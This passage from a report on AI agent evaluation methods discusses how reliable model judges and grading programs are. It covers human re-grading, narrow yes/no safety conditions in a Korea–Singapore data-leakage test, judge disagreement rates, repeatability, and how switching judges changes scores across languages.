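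People can also correct the grader after the runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined every run the grader had marked as failed and changed the verdict only if the evidence clearly showed success. The published results include both the original and the corrected scores. This procedure can only raise a score, because reviewers don't check the passing runs for false positives.

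### Narrow factual conditions

A judge that has to decide whether an agent "behaved safely" must first decide what safe means. In their test of data leaks, the institutes of Korea and Singapore made most of those decisions in advance. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes between 5 and 15 conditions per task, each with a yes-or-no answer. The teams avoided conditions such as "No sensitive information was disclosed in any email" and wrote "No API keys were disclosed in any email", which leaves the judge less to interpret. (An API key is a kind of password for software.)

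The two institutes made 660 runs, and people checked a tenth of them. These reviewers disagreed with the judge on 6% of correctness verdicts in Singapore's runs and 7% in Korea's, and on 18% of safety verdicts in both. Some of the safety disagreements arose because the judge treated reading private data as a leak, even when the agent didn't share the data. In others, the judge applied its own standard of what was sensitive instead of the task's guidelines.

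These rates look much better than those in the joint test, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The joint test counted one verdict for each run, while the later rates appear to count individual conditions. Singapore's tasks had on average about five correctness conditions and four safety conditions. If the judge's errors were independent of one another, the chance of at least one disagreement in a run would be:

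- correctness: 1 − 0.94⁵ = 27%
- safety: 1 − 0.82⁴ = 55%

Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, so the true shares would be lower, but they would still exceed 6% and 18%. The later test also used different agents, a different judge and different tasks, without the malicious users and planted instructions that had caused many of the earlier disagreements. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the narrower questions. The later test also did not compare languages.

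Narrow conditions can still help with translated names. A condition can identify a recipient by ID number or, where the name itself matters, specify that either script is acceptable. Someone has to write these conditions for every task, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute found this time-consuming and had difficulty covering everything relevant.

### Cost, repeatability and a change of judge

The joint test produced 2,808 runs across nine languages and two agents, so its two judges had to give 5,616 verdicts, each on a full trajectory. For short answers, a tester can save money by calling the judge only when an exact match fails, as the OpenJarvis scorer for GAIA does. This saves least in the languages where exact matches fail most often. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, an exact match would have settled about 43% of the answers in English but only 14% in Bengali.

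A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Veritas* (2026) audited 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test that uses one model judge for all its tasks. In 72 of them, the judge changed its verdict when given identical input again, and in 47 it rejected a correct paraphrase. Grading programs give repeatable verdicts, but those verdicts can still be wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task, the same audit confirmed that 27 of 82 programs accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. The audit was looking for faults, so ordinary runs would probably trigger them less often.

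Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but triples the cost. If the judge accepts a particular correct answer 80% of the time, the majority will accept it about 90% of the time. But if the judge accepts it only 30% of the time, the majority will accept it about 22% of the time. Repetition therefore increases errors for languages or types of name that the judge usually gets wrong.

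Replacing the judge can change the scores even if the agent stays the same. In *AMA-Bench*, the main judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers and with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%. The three judges that Nam and colleagues used to judge whole runs agreed with one another 87% to 90% of the time. If most of the changed verdicts are in one language, a new judge can make an agent appear to have improved in that language.

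Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. In one of the runs that Nam and colleagues examined, an agent recommended a table with a round top and slim legs, and a photo on the website confirmed both features. The notes made from the screenshots left them out, so all three judges wrongly treated the recommendation as unsupported. A tester who has to change judges can score the same saved runs with both the old and new judge, compare the results in each language, and have a person read the runs where the judges disagree.
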